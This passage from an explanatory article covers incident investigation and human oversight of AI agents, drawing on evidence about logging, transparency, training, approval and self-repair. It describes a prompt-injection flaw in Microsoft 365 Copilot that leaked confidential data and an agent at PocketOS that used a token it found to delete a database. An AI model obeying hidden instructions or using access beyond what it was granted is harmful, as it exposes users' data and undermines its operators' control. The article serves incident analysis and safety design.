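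OpenAI chose the period METR could examine and was able to remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. METR accepted no payment apart from the credits, but acknowledges considering whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the LessWrong post about the report, called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". OpenAI also published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

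### Incident reports written by AI

After most outages, an engineer rather than an outside investigator writes a report of two or three pages, often called a postmortem. Many engineers dislike the job. Palcuie now gives Claude the incident's chat messages, a transcript of the video call and a template, and Claude writes a draft. It is good at the tedious parts, such as putting together a timeline.

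Palcuie says the result is readable and convincing but "really bad at root causes". Claude tends to settle on one cause, such as a new release, when an incident usually has several, including the company processes that let the release do so much damage. It also lacks the system's history. If nobody had ever tested a backup database, for example, the reason might be a decision that someone made years ago and never wrote down, so Claude couldn't find it in the chat from the night of the outage.

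Palcuie has seen unchecked reports spread through a company and cause what he calls "a loss of truth". If Claude later reads those reports to summarise past outages, it will repeat their mistakes. His team therefore asks Claude to insert a "todo" wherever it is unsure, and doesn't treat a report as official until people have resolved every todo. This helps, but it catches only the gaps that Claude notices. A reviewer also has to look for causes that the draft leaves out, which is harder after reading a persuasive account of a different cause.

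These are one engineer's observations, but METR had similar trouble with its AI analysts, whose long reports often didn't highlight the most important findings. People also write neat stories with a single cause, and when they review failures they are prone to a mistake that makes such stories more convincing.

### "All of the necessary data was available"

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once you know it happened. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, then asked everyone how likely each possible outcome had been. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at about 57%. In another experiment, Fischhoff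 asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but knowing it still influenced their answers.

Reviewers of an accident already know how it ended. Woods and Sarter suggest that one sign of a "going sour" accident is that reviewers say things like "All of the necessary data was available" and ask why nobody put it together. Even if the remark is true, it is a poor test of the people involved, because they didn't yet know which data would matter.

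In the online shop example, the engineer took 17 minutes to find the fatal log entry. That seems slow only to someone who already knows to search for "connection limit". At 2:24 the engineer faced a burst of checkout errors and perhaps thousands of new log lines, and the restart five minutes earlier was an obvious suspect.

A fairer test is to reconstruct what was on the engineer's screen at each moment, then show it in the same order to colleagues who don't know the outcome. If most of them also suspect the restart, the company should probably improve the display or the alerts rather than blame the engineer. The same caution applies to agents, because a warning the agent overlooked stands out more in the trace to a reader who knows about the damage.

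Investigators can also reduce hindsight bias by changing the order of their work. Yan described each agent's action and judged what it could have led to before classifying the damage that followed. This helps, but Yan had already read the reports and acknowledges that the method is not the same as not knowing the outcome. Yan also distinguished between users' claims, evidence from logs, explanations from the software's maintainers and Yan's own inferences. This is a good habit for any incident report, because a guess can easily be mistaken for a fact once someone copies it into a summary.

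### What to keep, and for how long

Investigators can use only records that someone saved before anyone knew they would be needed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the kinds of causes an investigator might have to test. Some come from how a company built the agent, such as its training or standing instructions, and others from its circumstances, such as an unclear task or a misleading web page. The agent can also make an error in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The approach borrows from aviation, where a widely used scheme traces accidents from a pilot's error back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation.

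They recommend that companies keep three kinds of records:

- Activity logs should contain every input and output of the model and of the software around it, with times and identifiers for the session and the component.
- System documentation should include the exact version, settings such as temperature, and a history of changes to the model and the surrounding software.
- Tool records should show what the agent tried to do with each tool, how it got access, what errors occurred, and the tool's state before, during and after.

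The tool records would have been especially useful at PocketOS. A record of how the agent got access would have identified the token it found, and a record of the storage system's state might have shown sooner that the backups still existed.

Ezell and colleagues use a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, to show what outsiders can't learn without such records. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential information. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices describe what happened. But outsiders can't tell whether the assistant mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway, so they can't judge whether the fix was adequate.

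Complete logs also contain private conversations, business secrets and sometimes passwords. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping them for a limited period by default, and longer if someone opens an investigation or the agent does risky work, such as making purchases. They report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and that some approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. Thirty days is long enough to investigate an outage that everyone notices, but the logs would be gone by the time someone found a file that had been corrupted two months earlier.

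The EU's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of critical infrastructure, to design them to record events automatically. Both providers and the organisations using the systems will generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

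Most coding and on-call agents probably don't count as high-risk under the Act, so companies will largely decide what records to keep. Even for high-risk systems, the Act's general logging rule doesn't specifically require companies to store prompts or written reasoning, so a company could comply and still be unable to explain why its agent acted as it did.

The Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues note that a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice asked for a "root cause analysis", but that the EU had not said how to carry one out or what information to use.

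## Which displays, training and handover rules help

Logs and traces help people understand an automation surprise afterwards, but better displays, training and rules for sharing control can help during one. Most experiments on these measures involved pilots, plant operators or students working with simpler automation than today's AI agents, so advice about agents is partly guesswork.

### What a display should show

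The leaking water tank described earlier shows what operators are missing. After 18 minutes its level was still normal, because the refill valve was replacing everything that leaked out. A display of the automation's own work could have shown this:

| Item | After 18 minutes |
|---|---|
| Current goal | Keep the tank full |
| Current action | Refilling at 18 litres a second, up from 8 ten minutes ago |
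| Next action | Open the valve further |
| Limit | 20 litres a second |
| Remaining margin | About two minutes until the level starts to fall |

The margin is the most useful line because it shows operators how long they have to respond to a hidden trend. It is also the hardest to get right, because it assumes the leak will keep growing at the same rate.

*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* adds that an interface should support broader checks on what is operationally reasonable. On Air Inter 148, for example, a message that the aircraft was descending four times as fast as normal for an approach might have helped the crew.

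An equivalent display for an AI agent might show that the agent is trying to reduce checkout errors, will restart the payment service next, has no access to the database, and may attempt one more repair. This goes a little further than Yan's proposals, which mostly concern permissions, stopping and recovery.

### Is there a "free lunch"?

Researchers call a display transparent if it shows the operator what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. If the lumberjack model is right, automating less would reduce the problems when automation fails but also some of the benefits when it works. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) asked whether transparency could reduce the problems and keep the benefits, which would be a "free lunch".

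Wickens described an experiment in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a long run of good advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. The ordinary radar screen showed the traffic from above, which made conflicts between climbing and descending aircraft hard to see. Half the participants also had a side view showing the aircraft's heights. The side view helped a little in routine work and a lot when the aid first failed, and it improved situation awareness.

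This is encouraging, but the researchers didn't test what happened when a less automated aid failed, so the experiment can't show how much of the extra penalty for high automation the side view removed. Wickens acknowledged that the full experiment "remains to be done". The side view also showed the traffic rather than the aid's reasoning, so it might have helped controllers who had no aid.

*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, including Wickens. The table gives effect sizes, which put results from different experiments on a common scale. A positive number means transparency increased the outcome.

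| Outcome | Routine work | Recovery from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the automation | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Error rate | −1.02 | −0.44 |

People made fewer errors both when the automation worked and when it failed, which is roughly what Wickens hoped for. But the improvement after failures was less than half as large, so the gap in performance between the two situations may not have closed. People also depended more on the automation, especially in the failure studies, which seems undesirable when they need to notice its mistakes.

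In a less favourable meta-analysis, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Rajabiyazdi has published with Jamieson, so the two meta-analyses come from the two camps that disagree about the lumberjack effect. The meta-analyses may also have used different studies and measures.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a systematic review of 17 experiments, helps explain the disagreement. Nine of the experiments measured situation awareness, and some of those found that transparency improved it while others found no effect. Only two of the 17 found that transparency increased workload. The review's overall conclusion is cautiously positive, but 12 of the experiments used students or other people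 without expertise in the task.

The most relevant evidence for AI agents comes from three experiments with licensed nuclear crews in a full plant simulator, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019). In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed what the automatic controls on individual pieces of equipment were doing. In the third, software carried out whole procedures, and separate screens showing its activities brought no clear benefit. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators who had those screens detected fewer abnormal readings and checked the plant's information less. An AI agent that carries out a repair step by step is more like the software in the third experiment than the equipment controls in the first two.

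Transparent displays can also give operators too much to read. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), 24 US Army aviators did several simulated tasks at once while software took over some of the work when they seemed overloaded. Displays that explained the software's state and reasons increased the aviators' workload and worsened their understanding of the situation. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing such information selectively or on request. However, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people who could choose how much information to see were no more accurate than people with a fixed display.

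Other experiments asked people to accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, a more transparent display improved accuracy, but it didn't offset the harm of having 12 seconds to decide instead of 25. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024) varied how often the advice was right. Transparency made people less likely to reject good advice when the advice was right 65% of the time, but not when it was right 90% of the time. Transparency may therefore help less with very reliable automation, whose rare failures are the hardest to catch.

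People may treat an explanation as a substitute for checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), transparency didn't make decisions more accurate, and people verified the automation less. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) separated the effects of extra information from those of recommendations. Recommendations made people worse at telling whether the system's information was accurate, but made their decisions faster and more accurate overall. The extra information significantly improved accuracy only when it came with a recommendation.

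Transparency probably makes some failures less severe, but a company shouldn't give an agent more authority on the assumption that a good display will offset the added risk. The evidence is strongest for displays that show the state of the equipment or the traffic, which an operator can use to check the automation, and much weaker for long accounts of an agent's reasoning.

### Training for the unexpected

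Pilots often rehearse the same emergencies and know which one is coming. In the 2013 experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams, all the pilots responded correctly when the emergencies matched their training, but they struggled with unexpected ones.

PsyPost (2018) described an experiment by Landman's team on less predictable training. Twenty airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft. Half knew what would fail and repeated very similar runs. For the others, who knew only that something would go wrong, the researchers mixed up the failures and varied their timing and the wind.

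In the main test, one engine gradually lost power and the rudder then lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised handling both problems but not landing with them. To land safely, they had to realise that the controls could not counter the uneven thrust at low speed. Pilots whose training had been unpredictable were slower to identify failures during practice, but in the test they understood the situation better and used throttle and airspeed more effectively.

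The groups did not differ significantly in another surprise test, a false airspeed reading that neither had practised. This suggests that varied practice helped pilots apply what they had learned to a new situation, rather than making them better at handling surprises in general. But with ten pilots in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest general benefit.

Training can also teach people how to respond to surprise itself. In *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) taught 12 pilots to calm down, read out the basic instruments, form a hypothesis, and then make a plan. Twelve others practised without the procedure. All 24 then faced four problems, including a false stall warning and cargo that broke loose and pushed the nose up.

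The trained pilots made better decisions, but their immediate responses were worse. Although the researchers had told them that flying the aircraft came first, and they had agreed, they sometimes started the checklist at the wrong moment. A checklist meant to help pilots think clearly also gives them another task, which can get in the way when the aircraft needs attention within seconds.

EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, also published an evaluation in which pilots who used a technique for managing startle collected information more effectively after an unexpected event. The technique might help because startle may slow pilots' responses. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* found that pilots who were more startled by an event responded more slowly to a second task. But when the researchers compared whole scenarios,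 other differences such as workload hid the relationship.

Software teams can practise by breaking a test system and having engineers find the fault, as Kalache recommends. The experiments with pilots suggest keeping the fault secret and varying it. Some exercises could include a confident but wrong diagnosis from an agent, or a change the agent made without telling anyone. Engineers would probably take longer to finish, so a team that judged its training by speed during practice might wrongly go back to the easier version. None of this shows that exercises shorten real outages. Engineers also usually have more time than pilots, so practice with unfamiliar faults may matter more to them than learning to cope with being startled.

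### Approval, veto and the return of control

An agent can ask permission before it acts, or it can announce an action and go ahead unless someone objects. The difference matters most when nobody answers, because an agent that needs approval does nothing and the outage continues, while an agent that only allows for a veto goes ahead. A veto also requires a delay long enough for someone to read the announcement, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which was too short for that.

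Endsley and Kiris included both arrangements, and the loss of awareness they found is weak evidence for approval. The Army experiment also supports approval, since aviators who chose when to hand a task to the software understood the situation better than those whose software took over by itself. However, that result concerns handing work over, and taking it back may be different.

Approving an agent's requests takes time and attention. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests a day, and one in 1,000 would do serious harm. An engineer would see a harmful request about once every 20 working days, after approving roughly 1,000 harmless ones. Because approving a request lets the work continue and nearly every refusal turns out to have been unnecessary, the engineer may soon approve requests without reading them. Research on advice gives some reason to expect this, since Gegoff and colleagues note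 that in some earlier work people given more explanation became biased towards agreeing with the automation.

Once approval becomes routine, it costs as much as before but protects much less. Suppose 5% of an agent's proposed repairs are wrong, and waiting for approval adds ten minutes to each repair. If engineers catch half of the wrong ones, approval saves time overall only when a wrong repair would cost more than 400 minutes:

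10 / (0.05 × 0.5) = 400

If they catch only a tenth, the figure rises to 2,000 minutes, or more than 33 hours. Waiting for approval would then be worthwhile only for something like deleting a database.

The best remedy is probably for agents to ask less often. If Kiro's incident agent asked only about tool calls that do more than read data, an engineer would get 31 requests for every 1,000 calls. On the night Somarouthu describes, the engineer read a finished brief and answered with a single sentence. One decision with its evidence attached is easier to take seriously than 31 pop-ups. Each request should also describe what will change and whether anyone can undo it.

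Operators also need warning before automation hands a problem back, rather than an abrupt disconnection like the one on Air France 447. In the tank example, an alarm on the refill would have given the operator much more time than the level alarm did. Early warnings require a detectable trend, which a sudden failure may not provide, and they also produce false alarms. But when an AI agent tries to repair a fault, the software around it can alert an engineer after the first failed repair instead of waiting until the agent has no more repairs to try.

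### When should an agent stop trying?

Neither MCAS nor Amazon's automatic failover had a limit that stopped its repeated actions in time. An AI agent has more reason to retry because it can vary its repairs, but each failure is also evidence that it has misunderstood the problem.

Suppose an agent understands 80% of the faults it meets and misunderstands the other 20%. Each repair it tries has a 90% chance of working if the agent understands the fault, and a 10% chance if it doesn't.

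| Attempt | Chance that it works, if all earlier ones failed | Chance that the agent has misunderstood the fault, if this one fails too |
|---|---|---|
| First | 74% | 69% |
| Second | 35% | 95% |
| Third | 14% | 99% |

With these invented numbers, two attempts would be a sensible limit, especially if a failed repair can do damage. The right limit depends on the agent and the repair. The agents that Clark and colleagues tested often fixed a problem after a wrong first diagnosis, so a strict limit would prevent some lucky successes. A harmless restart might be worth trying more times than a database change.

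The limit has to cover all the agents working on an incident, or ten agents could make two attempts each. Somarouthu describes a shared tracker that ensures that when ten agents notice the same incident, they send another team only one request for help. A shared count of repair attempts could work the same way, and it should persist when any agent restarts.

### Undoing, pausing and containing

Some mistakes will get past any limit, so it helps if people can reverse them. An agent can move a file to a holding area instead of deleting it, or save the old settings before changing them. Keeping the old copies costs money, and a company may be required to delete some data promptly. Some mistakes also can't be reversed, such as sending an email or leaking a password.

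Before they start looking for the cause, engineers can also pause every automated system that makes changes, including AI agents, scheduled jobs and new software releases. The readings then change only because of the fault, the customers or the engineers. This would prevent the fight between people and agents that Hochstein imagines.

But a complete pause can be dangerous if it stops automation that is protecting the system, such as the tank's refill valve or the pumps at Three Mile Island. It is safer to revoke the agents' permission to make changes first, and leave protective automation running until someone has checked what depends on it.

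A third possibility is for an agent to fix the problems it causes. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested this on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5, so it provides more direct evidence about AI agents than the experiments on displays and pilots. AIR, short for Agent Incident Response, uses rules with three parts: the tool that triggers a check, a description in ordinary language of what counts as an incident, and instructions for fixing it.

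In one example, an agent preparing a report copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. A rule makes the agent check for this, delete the copy, and look for other exposed files. The agent then abandons its original task and writes a new rule to block similar plans.

The researchers gave risky tasks to a coding agent, an agent controlling a simulated household robot, and an agent using a web browser. They judged by hand whether an incident had occurred and whether the response had worked.

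| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 567 | 542 | All 122 that the researchers considered repairable |
| Household robot | 143 | 143 | 134 |
| Web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 |

These are good results, but Xiao and colleagues considered 78% of the coding incidents irreversible. AIR's checks run after each action, so it can delete a stray copy of a file but can't bring back a deleted original. At PocketOS, AIR could have raised an alarm and perhaps prevented a second deletion, but only after the database was gone.

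When the agents had to work out their own repairs without specific instructions, the success rate fell from 92% to 81% for the household robot and from 98% to 77% for the browser agent. This is a good reason to write playbooks before an incident. Rules written by a model were less reliable. Some called for impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file, and the researchers recommend that people check them.

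The new blocking rules also seemed to work. Across 100 coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to six in the second and none in the third. But the agents repeated the same tasks in each round, so this mostly shows that AIR can stop an agent from repeating a mistake.

AIR made safe tasks take about 1.4 times as long. It raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, although the browser agent completed only eight of its 35 safe tasks. The researchers did not report a similar test for the coding agent, which is the closest of the three to an on-call agent. They also wrote their rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, but a real surprise may be one that no rule covers. The agent that caused the incident also judges whether one has occurred. Xiao and colleagues suggest passing uncertain cases to a person, but no human operators took part in the tests.

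### A handover note

When an agent reaches its limit, the engineer who takes over needs more than a diagnosis. In the brief that Somarouthu describes, the agent ruled out competing explanations, reported that customers were affected, and recommended a next step. An agent that can change a system also has to report every change it has made and anything it has started but not finished.

The note should give the evidence against each rejected explanation, because agents sometimes reject the right one. It should link each claim to a log entry or query, so that the engineer can check the note against records the agent didn't write. It also has to be short enough to read at night. Here is an invented example from an online shop:

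| Item | Agent's note at 2:35 a.m. |
|---|---|
| Problem | Checkout errors began at 2:10. The cause is unknown. |
| Actions and results | 2:16: restarted the payment service. Errors stayed at about 30%. 2:24: raised the database connection limit from 200 to 300. Errors fell to 12%, then returned to 25% by 2:31. |
| Explanations rejected | Payment provider outage: test payments succeed. New release: the last one was 19 hours before the errors began. This is weak evidence, because a release can cause trouble later. |
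| Not yet checked | Database disk errors. Unusual customer traffic. |
| Present state | 25% of checkouts fail. The connection limit is still 300. I have used both permitted repairs and can no longer make changes. |
| Still pending | A copy of the database, started at 2:29, should finish at about 2:50. It will not receive customer traffic automatically. The nightly backup will start at 3:00 unless someone stops it. |
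| Decision needed | Whether to postpone the backup, which will put more load on the database. |

The brief improvement after 2:24 may be the best clue in the note, though it is easy to leave out of a summary because the repair failed. Something could be using up connections as fast as the agent adds them, and the engineer can look for that before the backup starts.
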